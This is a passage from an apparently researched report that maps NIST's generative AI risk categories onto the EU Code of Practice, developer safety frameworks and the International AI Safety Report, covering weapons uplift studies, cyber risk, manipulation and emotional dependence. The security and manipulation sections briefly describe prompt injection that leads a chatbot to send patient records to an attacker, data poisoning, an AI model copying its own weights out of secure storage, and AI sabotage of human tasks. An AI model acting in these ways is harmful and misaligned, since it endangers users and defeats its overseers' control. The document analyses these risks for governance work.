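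The footnote links NIST's categories to broad headings, including the ambiguous "systemic risks", rather than to the individual risks in the interim report. It can therefore be used to sort a risk register, but it does not show that any two categories are equivalent.

### Other crosswalks and shared taxonomies

The largest attempt to put such lists into one scheme is the MIT AI Risk Repository. In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues ran a search that returned 17,288 records, from which they kept 43 documents. They later added 31 more that experts recommended, including the NIST Profile. By March 2026 the database held 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

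Slattery and colleagues classify each risk in two ways. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release. The domain taxonomy has seven broad areas, such as misinformation, divided into 24 subdomains. The researchers could place 1,506 of the risks (87%) in the domain taxonomy. Most of the others were too vague or did not meet their definition of a risk. On average, a document covered only eight of the 24 subdomains.

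The repository is a good place to look for risks that a comparison has missed, but it is weak evidence that two categories match:

- The subdomains are wide. One of them covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, so malware and nuclear weapons can share a label.
- Each risk goes into the single most relevant subdomain, even when it belongs in several.
- One reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary. The researchers have not formally tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.
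- Similar dangers can end up apart. Using AI to develop weapons belongs to one subdomain, and an AI system's possession of dangerous capabilities, including weapons development, belongs to another. NIST's CBRN category and a developer's capability category could therefore appear unrelated.

The repository also does not contain all four lists this comparison needs. Its 74 documents include the 2025 Safety Report but not the 2026 edition, the Code, or the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Citations of its totals should give the version, because the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists over 1,700 risks for version 4 but, further down the same page, still describes a database of over 1,600 risks from 65 documents.

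Galdon Clavell and colleagues tested their own taxonomy of 70 detailed risks against NIST's twelve categories. They found that it covered seven directly and four partially, and they recorded Intellectual Property as a gap. The result is not independent, because the company was checking its own product and its own auditors made the matches. Their method of grading matches is more useful. They linked one of their risks, worse outcomes for protected groups, to ten items in other documents. They rated nine of these links "close" and none "exact", partly because a harm and an instruction to assess harm differ in kind.

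The remaining link, to NIST's Harmful Bias or Homogenization, is a "broad match", meaning that NIST's category is broader than the Eticas risk. A reader used to IR 8477 could easily get this backwards, because there the Eticas risk would be a "subset of" NIST's category. Every table should label the broader item.

*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's catalogue of risks and its open-source tools, which store links between several taxonomies, including NIST's. The catalogue's page on hallucination lists two related risks, NIST's Confabulation and Overreliance from a list by the security organisation OWASP. The link to Confabulation is sound, because both terms refer to false output. Overreliance, however, is a mistake by the user, which NIST puts under Human-AI Configuration. Software that followed the links from Overreliance to hallucination and then to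 Confabulation would match Overreliance to the wrong NIST category. Links between lists can be chained safely only if every link means that the two categories are the same. The page also attributes Confabulation to the AI Risk Management Framework, although the category belongs to the Profile.

Some other published schemes serve different purposes. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* sorts 314 risk categories from eight government policies and 16 company policies, but it appeared in June 2024, before NIST published the final Profile. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* compares NIST's parent framework with the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It can help a company combine its compliance processes, but it does not match the twelve categories to the Code's systemic risks.

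### Common errors

#### Matching on a shared word

Risk lists sometimes use one name for different risks, or different names for one risk. Slattery and colleagues call these "jingle jangle" fallacies, a term from psychology. Their example is "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens. These risks have different causes and need different remedies. The opposite mistake would be to record hallucination as missing from the Profile because NIST calls it Confabulation. Comparing definitions takes longer than searching for a word, but it prevents both mistakes.

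#### Treating a source as a harm

Suppose a company buys a dataset of unknown origin, and a model trained on it reveals people's medical records. A risk register that treats both "Value Chain and Component Integration" and "Data Privacy" as harms will count this event twice. Treating a source of risk as a harm can also make another list appear to have a gap. "Value chain" is not among the Code's four specified risks, but untraceable components could still be relevant when a developer analyses the sources of another risk. The table should label such an item as a source and name the harms it can lead to.

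#### Treating a mention as coverage

NIST notes in its entry on Confabulation that a language model could falsely claim to be human, but it does not list deception by AI systems as a separate category. Likewise, the Code mentions privacy only as a candidate for screening. The difference between mentioning a risk and covering it matters most when researchers compare documents in bulk. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project with CSET that classified more than 1,000 governance documents to find out which risks they cover.

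A reasonable rule is to count a risk as covered only if the document defines it and attaches at least one action or duty to it, and to list any other risk it names in the table as "mentioned only". Galdon Clavell and colleagues apply a similarly strict standard, which they call "named gaps over weak matches". Their taxonomy includes leaks of proprietary information, which they could have counted as a partial match with NIST's Intellectual Property category. They recorded a gap instead because an audit of an AI system cannot settle copyright or patent questions, and a user who saw a match might not look for help elsewhere.

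## Weapons and cyberattacks, the risks on every list

Two of NIST's twelve categories, CBRN Information or Capabilities and Information Security, have close but not exact counterparts in almost every other list. NIST counts any help that makes an attack easier, while the European Commission and the developers count only help that could make a large difference. The one gap is that Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks.

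### How the weapons definitions compare

NIST defines its category as easier access to, or synthesis of, harmful information or design capabilities related to CBRN weapons "or other dangerous materials or agents". In the Code, the European Commission defines the corresponding systemic risk as enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials. A model can pose this risk if it makes it significantly easier for malicious actors to begin, or lets them do significantly more damage, at any stage from design to use. Developers are more specific and usually name a type of person and the ability the model would give them.

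The last column of the table gives each relation in the terms of IR 8477.

| Document | Weapons covered | What qualifies | NIST's category is |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Profile (2024) | CBRN and other dangerous materials | Easier access to harmful information or design capabilities | n/a |
| The Code (2025) | CBRN | Significantly lower barriers or significantly greater impact, in attacks or accidents | Overlapping |
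| Safety Report (2026) | Biological and chemical | No threshold | Broader |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Biological and chemical | People with basic technical training get significant help with known weapons, or a well-funded team can develop new ones without a world-leading specialist | Broader |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Biological and chemical | People with basic training can create known threats, or an expert can develop a highly dangerous new one | Broader |
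| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources get enough help to add severe expected harm | Broader |

The word "significantly" accounts for most of the difference between NIST and the Commission. If a chatbot gathers published facts about a toxic chemical and saves a malicious user an afternoon of searching, it has eased access to harmful information, so the case fits NIST's category. The case would probably not fit the Code's category, because the user could have found the same facts without much trouble.

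Accidents are the main reason for recording the pair as overlapping. If a legitimate laboratory follows a model's mistaken advice and releases a pathogen, the Code's definition covers the accident but NIST's does not, because nobody gained access to harmful information. The closest category in the Profile would be Confabulation.

NIST's April 2024 draft is closer to the Commission's Code on this risk than the final Profile is. The draft defined the risk as "lowered barriers to entry or eased access" to harmful information, as quoted in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024). NIST dropped "barriers to entry" from the final Profile and added design capabilities. The Commission later used the dropped phrase in the Code.

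OpenAI's entry is the hardest to classify. Its "Critical" threshold for biology and chemistry also includes a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. NIST's definition is mainly about people who gain access to something, but NIST also recommends monitoring whether AI systems have access to relevant data and tools. That recommendation is enough to treat this case as part of NIST's category, though another mapper could reasonably record an overlap.

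#### Who gains what ability

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first concerns weapons that already exist. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

The second threshold concerns new weapons that could cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, and such specialists might number in the hundreds worldwide. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 to match the threat it is concerned about more closely, so a table that cites an earlier version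 will have the wrong wording.

OpenAI's two thresholds follow a similar pattern, with "High" covering novices and known threats and "Critical" covering experts and new threats. Google DeepMind has a single level, which depends on how much harm the company would expect in a set of reference scenarios. Outsiders who don't know those scenarios would struggle to check whether a model had reached that level.

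These definitions also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023. The Commission's definition gives no date. A fixed date prevents small increases from being overlooked as they add up. Each new model may add only a little to what the previous one offered, so every release could look harmless compared with last year's models, even if the total increase since 2021 was large.

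#### Radiological and nuclear weapons

Three of the documents in the table cover only the biological and chemical half of "CBRN". The 2026 Safety Report has a chapter on biological and chemical risks but none on radiological or nuclear ones. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capability and puts nuclear and radiological weapons in its research categories. Anthropic has no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons.

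AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents, summarises the October 2024 version of the policy, which required stricter safeguards for models that could help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The current version names only chemical and biological weapons, so a crosswalk that still shows Anthropic as covering CBRN is out of date.

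The omission may reflect differences in what makes each weapon hard to build. A nuclear weapon requires material that states guard closely and a chatbot cannot supply. Information may be a larger part of the difficulty with some biological weapons. NIST includes all four types in its definition, but the research it discusses in the entry concerns biology and chemistry, so the Profile offers little evidence about radiological or nuclear weapons.

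Because OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, they must still assess radiological and nuclear risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers CBRN for that reason. A crosswalk is safest with one row for biological and chemical weapons and another for radiological and nuclear weapons, because a single "CBRN" row would hide the gap.

### What the early uplift studies found

NIST stated in 2024 that language models gave would-be attackers minimal help, and it linked to two trials as evidence. The trials compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet.

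OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course, for a study it published in January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists in that half had a version without the usual refusals. Graders marked the written answers out of ten. Average accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

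*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND, reports the other trial. Twelve teams of three people had seven weeks to plan a fictional attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts who graded the plans found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were between teams with a model and teams without one.

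These results do not rule out that the models helped. OpenAI had about 25 people in each arm of its trial and RAND had only 12 teams, so both studies could easily have missed a moderate effect. Both also tested written work rather than laboratory skill, and used models that are now several generations old.

NIST also linked to a more worrying 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Soice and colleagues asked students without scientific training to question chatbots about causing a pandemic, and within an hour the chatbots had given them information that the researchers considered dangerous. But no comparison group used a search engine alone, so the exercise could not measure how much more the chatbots helped than a search engine would have.

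NIST drew the cautious conclusion from this research that the effect of generative AI would depend on what barriers malicious actors faced, and whether access to information was one of them. Making a chemical or biological agent would still require expertise, materials and infrastructure. A study of chatbots alone would not detect the risk from biological design tools, which are specialised AI systems trained on scientific data. NIST distinguished these tools from chatbots and warned that they could add design capabilities beyond those of a language model.

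### Evidence on biological and chemical weapons since 2025

Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 developers could no longer rely on the finding that models gave minimal help, and that several added safeguards to new models as a precaution.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is an example. In a small trial reported in the model's system card, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, but it could not rule this out, so it applied them. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

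A larger trial in a real laboratory found that language models helped much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for work with viruses. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not significant. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

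The two trials measured different things, so both results could be right. A model may help someone write a much better plan without giving them the practical skill to carry it out, a distinction NIST drew in 2024. But so few people in either group of the laboratory trial finished the series that it could have missed a real benefit. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence about trained scientists or the models of late 2026.

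#### Safeguards in practice

GovAI notes that Anthropic now commits to keeping at least ASL-3 protections at both of its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These protections include access controls, security measures and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

Classifiers can also block legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on that model by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. Anthropic continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. The Code encourages such precision. In a recital, the European Commission gives the example of reducing biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities, and acknowledges that targeted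 methods take more technical effort than blunt ones.

A crosswalk should not treat a safeguard in a published policy as proof that the safeguard is working everywhere. In the same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that, for 11 months, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had not covered its contractors' exchanges with its models. Anthropic had disclosed the gap in its own risk report. The disclosure does not show that any contractor sought dangerous information.

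In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could support the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). The users were scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Many thresholds in the definitions above concern novices, and an experienced user may need quite different help. The announcement is evidence of worrying use but does not measure uplift, because nobody knows how far the same people would have got without the model.

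#### How to measure uplift

The most direct method is a human uplift study, in which researchers compare people who have an AI system with people who do not, usually after assigning them at random. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about such studies. They found methodological problems at every stage and described emerging remedies, such as standard task libraries and versioned test infrastructure. They also argue that other evaluation methods compare AI systems with one another and often fail to measure their effect on users.

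The Code sets some requirements for such tests but does not prescribe one type of study. Under Appendix 3, signatories must bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant malicious actors could, for example by giving it suitable tools. The European Commission also lists large enough samples and adequate statistical power among the ways to show that a result is valid. OpenAI's and RAND's early trials would have had difficulty showing adequate statistical power.

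In November 2026 NIST began its own work on evaluating uplift with a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The Profile had only summarised other people's uplift research, so common methods from NIST would be a substantial addition. They could make developers' results easier to compare, particularly if they specified which baseline to use. As a draft, however, it does not change the Profile's definition or its 2024 account of the evidence.

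Testing is also becoming less concentrated on biology. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI, the NIST centre that is also seeking comments on the uplift draft. A benchmark tests what a model can do, so a high score would not show how much a person gains from using it.

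### How the cyber definitions compare

NIST's Information Security category covers both attacks that people carry out with the help of AI and attacks on AI systems. The other lists have a category only for the first kind.

| Document | Attacks with the help of AI | Attacks on AI systems | NIST's category is |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Profile (2024) | Any cyberattack that AI makes easier, including phishing | Part of the category | n/a |
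| The Code (2025) | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | A source of risk and a security duty | Broader |
| Safety Report (2026) | Cyberattacks, as a form of malicious use | No separate category | Broader |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Automated attacks on well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of important weaknesses | A matter for safeguards | Broader |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | A matter for safeguards | Broader |
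| Anthropic (July 2026) | No threshold | A matter for safeguards | No counterpart |

Definitions of AI-assisted cyberattacks also differ mainly in scale. NIST's Information Security category covers hacking, malware and phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money), so it includes a small fraud that uses a chatbot to write convincing emails. The European Commission confines the Code's definition to large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, which would exclude the chatbot fraud. As with weapons, a model qualifies if it significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or increases the impact they could achieve, for example by finding weaknesses automatically.

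OpenAI's cyberattack thresholds depend on how much of the work the model can do and how well defended the target is. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of weaknesses that matter in practice. "Critical" includes a model that can find previously unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention. These thresholds are based on automation, whereas OpenAI's biological thresholds are mostly based on a person gaining an ability. An uplift study would be a poor test for "Critical" because the human contributes so little.

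Anthropic's table of thresholds has four rows: known chemical or biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The last row mentions weapons development, but no row sets a threshold for cyberattacks. This may be partly because the company defines catastrophic risk in terms of harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic says it addresses other concerns in its usage policy and legal requirements in separate documents. As a signatory of the Code, it must still assess cyber offence. A crosswalk should therefore record that this policy has no cyber threshold, without implying that Anthropic ignores the risk.

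### Evidence on cyberattacks

The evidence for cyber risk was already stronger in 2024 than that for biological risk. NIST cited reports that language models could discover some weaknesses in computer systems and write code to exploit them. It also warned that skilled attackers might develop AI assistants to help them avoid detection or gain wider access once inside a system.

Since then, attackers have used AI in practice. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 Safety Report that, according to AI companies' security analyses, malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools to assist their operations. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the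 work.

Models have also become more capable. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find severe software weaknesses automatically. Another example is OpenAI's Astra, which the company classed as "Critical".

The cyber evidence is in one respect easier to interpret than the biological evidence, because researchers can let a model attack a test system and see whether it gets in, but cannot ethically let a novice attempt a real biological weapon. A successful attack on a test system still does not show how much damage a model would cause in the world, partly because defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first. The Commission lists the balance between attack and defence among the Code's sources of systemic risk.

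### Attacks on AI systems

The second half of Information Security covers attacks on the AI system itself, and NIST describes two main kinds. In prompt injection, an attacker gives a model instructions that make it behave in unintended ways, sometimes by hiding them in a web page or document that the model will read. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data. NIST also includes protecting code and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's controls.

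Under the Code, weaknesses of this kind are sources of risk, not systemic risks. Appendix 1.3 lists vulnerability to theft, vulnerability to the removal of a model's guardrails, and inadequate infrastructure security. Commitment 6 separately requires signatories to protect their models against unauthorised access and theft, and to plan for both outside attackers and insiders. The European Commission defines the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who have no existing access to the company and spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Its definition of an insider includes an AI model that copies its own weights out of secure storage.

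Developers also treat security mainly as a safeguard, and list the risk because of the model's dangerous abilities. For each of its chemical and biological thresholds, Anthropic recommends that companies make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of model weights will make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

NIST's approach is more useful to organisations that use AI but don't develop it. Suppose a hospital's chatbot reads a document with hidden instructions and sends patient records to an attacker. The hospital can record this under Information Security, with a link to Data Privacy. It would find little about this in a frontier safety framework, because the harm is far below the developers' thresholds and the chatbot needs no dangerous ability. The Code's security duty would not help much either, since it applies to the model's developer and is mainly meant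 to prevent the model's theft or release.

NIST has since covered this half of the category in more detail in its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft from that December. The profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to the risks of AI systems and also covers the use of AI for defence.

On 9 November 2026, Hamin and four co-authors from NIST, Northeastern University, the company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute published a draft on the attacks themselves. They classify attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and they describe ways to limit the damage. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as running software. It includes a new index of these attacks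 so that other documents can refer to each one precisely. Comments close on 18 December 2026.

The draft covers attacks on AI agents, so it corresponds only to the second half of Information Security. A crosswalk should not match it to the Code's cyber offence risk or to OpenAI's cyber thresholds. The simplest way to avoid that mistake is to split Information Security into two rows, one for attacks that use AI and one for attacks on AI systems. The first can then be matched to the other lists' cyber categories, and the second to those lists' security requirements.

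## False content, manipulation and over-reliance, where the lists overlap only in part

NIST's Confabulation, Information Integrity and Human-AI Configuration categories concern what people believe and how far they trust an AI system, and none has an exact counterpart in the other lists. NIST describes a model's output and the state of its user. The European Commission and Google describe attempts to change people's minds, and count only those with important targets or very large effects. A chatbot can therefore mislead someone without meeting the Code's definition of manipulation, and a campaign can manipulate people using only true statements.

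### How the definitions differ

Confabulation requires no bad intent, and NIST explains it as a natural result of how generative models work. A language model predicts the next word from patterns in its training data, and a likely continuation can still be false. The category also includes answers that contradict the user's prompt or the model's earlier answers, and invented reasoning or citations that make a wrong answer look well supported.

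Information Integrity concerns content in circulation. It includes disinformation, which people spread to deceive, and misinformation, which they spread without meaning to deceive. One of NIST's examples is a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon that went viral and caused a brief fall in the stock market. A false answer to a single user is Confabulation, but if thousands of people repost it, it also falls under Information Integrity.

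Human-AI Configuration covers how users relate to a system, including over-reliance, emotional entanglement, aversion and treating the system as if it were human. NIST notes that excessive trust can make confabulation more dangerous.

The Code's harmful manipulation category concerns deliberate influence. The European Commission defines the risk as helping someone carry out a "strategic distortion" of what people think or how they act. The targets are either large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, and the methods can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The Commission emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Because the target can be a single decision-maker, the category extends beyond propaganda. Using a model to talk a finance minister into a disastrous decision could qualify, even if no false content reached the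 public.

Elsewhere in the Code, the Commission lists a tendency to "hallucinate" or produce misinformation as a source of systemic risk, so a developer would consider it when working out how another risk might arise. False content is also one of the examples developers must draw on when they screen for additional risks.

Google DeepMind's threshold, introduced in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), depends on what a model can do. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a model reaches the threshold if talking to it can "systematically and substantially" change what people believe and do in certain high-stakes situations that Google has identified. These changes must also result in additional expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google still labels the threshold "exploratory" and warns that it may change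 substantially.

The 2026 Safety Report covers the same topics in three chapters: influence and manipulation, reliability challenges, and risks to human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person being fully aware of it or understanding it. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which relies on honest argument, but acknowledge that researchers disagree about the boundary between the two. The manipulation chapter therefore covers some persuasion that many people would consider harmless or even useful.

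The table gives the relation of each NIST category to its closest counterpart, in the terms of IR 8477.

| NIST category | The Code (2025) | Safety Report (2026) | Google (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | None; a source of other risks | Narrower than reliability challenges | None |
| Information Integrity | Overlaps with harmful manipulation | Overlaps with influence and manipulation | Overlaps with harmful manipulation |
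| Human-AI Configuration | None; public mental health is a candidate for screening | Overlaps with risks to human autonomy | None |

Confabulation is the simplest of the three categories to place. Bengio and colleagues treat hallucination as one kind of unreliability, alongside failures in basic reasoning, failures in using software tools, and breakdowns between AI agents that work together. Their chapter on unreliability covers all of Confabulation and much more.

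All three overlaps for Information Integrity concern large disinformation campaigns. NIST's category also includes honest mistakes that spread widely, which are not manipulation under any of the other definitions. Unlike NIST's category, the Code and Google's threshold both include persuasion that uses accurate information, if it meets their other conditions.

NIST's Human-AI Configuration category and the Safety Report's chapter on risks to human autonomy both cover over-reliance and emotional dependence. NIST's category also includes the opposite problem, in which an expert distrusts a useful system and works without it. The Safety Report's chapter also covers risks to society as a whole, such as a gradual loss of human control as institutions leave more decisions to AI.

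### Three cases under four documents

The cases below illustrate these differences. Each entry gives the most likely classification, but the second case depends on details that its short description leaves out.

| Case | NIST Profile | The Code | Safety Report (2026) | Google's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a legal citation | Confabulation | A source of risk, not a systemic risk | Reliability challenges | Outside its scope |
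| A group runs a personalised persuasion campaign before an election | Information Integrity, if the content is false or blurs fact and opinion | Harmful manipulation, if it distorts the views of a large population | Influence and manipulation | Covered only if the model reaches the threshold |
| A user becomes emotionally dependent on an AI companion | Human-AI Configuration | A candidate for screening | Risks to human autonomy | Outside its scope |

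#### The invented citation

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, and it makes one up. NIST lists this kind of error, as do Bengio and colleagues, who give non-existent precedents in legal briefs as an example of hallucination. If the lawyer files the brief without checking, NIST's Human-AI Configuration category applies too, because the harm comes partly from misplaced trust.

The disagreement is over whether the error is serious enough to list. Under the Code, invented citations would probably not qualify as a systemic risk, even if they turned up in thousands of law firms, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities and weaker models invent citations too. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at recalling facts, but even leading models still give confident wrong answers at significant rates.

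NIST warns that people may over-rely on generative AI partly because it is becoming more reliable, so better models do not necessarily cause less harm. A lawyer who finds a false citation in one of every five answers will check them all, but may stop checking if the rate falls to one in five hundred. A company that records only the error rate could report progress on Confabulation while its users became more exposed to the remaining errors.

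#### The election campaign

Suppose a political group uses chatbots that talk to two million voters and adapt their arguments to each person's age, job and worries. If the chatbots invent scandals about an opponent, this is disinformation, and NIST mentions campaigns that target particular demographic groups. But the campaign is hard to place under Information Integrity if every statement is true and the chatbots present opinions as opinions. NIST's Data Privacy category might still apply if the group used personal information without permission.

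The Code could still apply to the campaign if its content were true, because the Commission names persuasion and personalised targeting as means in their own right. It is harder to say whether honest argument can "distort" a belief. A developer could reasonably argue that it cannot, but this would be less convincing if the voters did not know they were talking to a machine, or if the chatbots picked only the facts that would frighten each person.

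The same campaign in a village with 900 voters would still fall within the Safety Report's chapter, but it would also be too small to count as targeting a large population. Google's threshold applies to the model, not the campaign, so a group could influence an election with a model below the threshold and Google's test results for that model would still be correct.

#### The dependent user

Suppose a lonely man talks to an AI companion for several hours a day and stops seeing his friends. This case would belong under NIST's Human-AI Configuration category, which mentions emotional entanglement. If the companion also encouraged him to harm himself, the case would belong under Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content too.

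The Commission includes public mental health among its examples for screening, and a large number of users would strengthen the case for treating dependence as a systemic risk. The link to advanced capabilities is again an obstacle, because people were forming such attachments before today's most capable models existed. NIST's 2024 entry already cited research on Replika, a companion app. Google's framework would also exclude the case, because its manipulation threshold concerns people who misuse a model, and dependence can develop without misuse.

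That last point is open to question. Bengio and colleagues report several studies in which products that developers had optimised for engagement fostered psychological dependence. If a company deliberately designed a companion to keep millions of people talking by means they could not detect, the design might count as a strategic distortion of their behaviour. The Code does not settle this. A developer that sells companions should record why it did or did not treat dependence as harmful manipulation, and should not assume that the absence of an outside attacker rules it out.

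### Experiments on persuasion

The largest persuasion experiment that Bengio and colleagues tabulate in the Safety Report involved 76,977 people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models, including some trained further to be persuasive, on 707 political issues. Bengio and colleagues put the effect at about 12 percentage points.

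The researchers found that post-training, which adjusts a model after its main training run, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and the choice of prompt increased it by as much as 27%. These are relative increases, not percentage points. Personalisation and model size had smaller effects. According to Bengio and colleagues, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.8 percentage points.

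Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by the models. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This links two categories that a crosswalk separates, because a company that tunes a model to persuade may also worsen an Information Integrity problem. It would be sensible for the company to fact-check the same conversations it uses to measure persuasion.

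Other experiments in the Safety Report's table compared AI with human persuaders:

| Topic | Participants | Effect of AI | Effect of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions, in conversation | 1,242 | 17 points | 9 points |
| Policy issues, in written text | 25,982 | 9 points | 8 points |
| Political propaganda, in written text | 8,221 | 21.2 points | 23 points |

AI had a clear advantage only in the trivia experiment, which involved conversation and simple questions with correct answers. In the propaganda experiment, real covert propaganda written by humans did slightly better than the AI texts. The three experiments used different tasks and measures, so readers can compare the AI and human figures only within a row.

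Two further studies bear more directly on the definitions. In the first, 1,506 people wrote about social media for five minutes while an AI system suggested biased text. Their beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of them detected the bias. This resembles the undetectable influence that the Commission singles out. The second study measured behaviour. AI sabotage attempts raised the error rate of 108 participants by 40 percentage points on realistic half-hour tasks. The sample was small, and the study had no human saboteurs for comparison.

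Google DeepMind has started to run experiments for its own threshold. A representative mentioned new tests with human participants in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), and Google DeepMind (2026) described a design the following March. Researchers record each participant's attitude, then randomly assign participants to use no AI, a model under "explicit steering", or a model under "non-explicit steering". They then measure attitudes again and look for changes in behaviour.

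The design separates how well manipulation works (efficacy) from how readily a model engages in it (propensity). This distinction helps in comparing the lists because Google's threshold refers only to capability, while the Commission lists both the capability and the tendency to manipulate as sources of risk. A model that could manipulate people very well but almost never did so would be a greater concern if someone misused it than in ordinary use.

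#### From the laboratory to an election

A 12-point shift in an experiment does not mean a campaign could move an electorate by 12 points. Participants have agreed to pay attention, and many of these studies measure only how far people agree with a statement. Voters may never see the message, and they also hear from friends, newspapers and the opposing side. Bengio and colleagues add that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, which limits how much a campaign gains from cheap AI text.

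Evidence from outside the laboratory is also modest. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own services found little sign that people widely shared the content. Only about 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. That figure could be too low, since it depends on someone recognising the content as synthetic, and it would not include private conversations with a chatbot.

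In an experiment with 2,190 people, three exchanges with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still present two months later. Many people would welcome that result, but the same ability can create false beliefs as well as correct them. Researchers do not yet know whether models are equally good at both.

### Evidence on dependence

The evidence on emotional dependence is harder to interpret. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, some of whom have developed strong emotional dependence or delusions. Some people have taken their own lives after long interactions with chatbots, though those cases were still under investigation when their Safety Report appeared. These cases show that severe harm can accompany heavy use, but not how often it does or whether the chatbot caused it.

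In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to report more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less socialising with other people.

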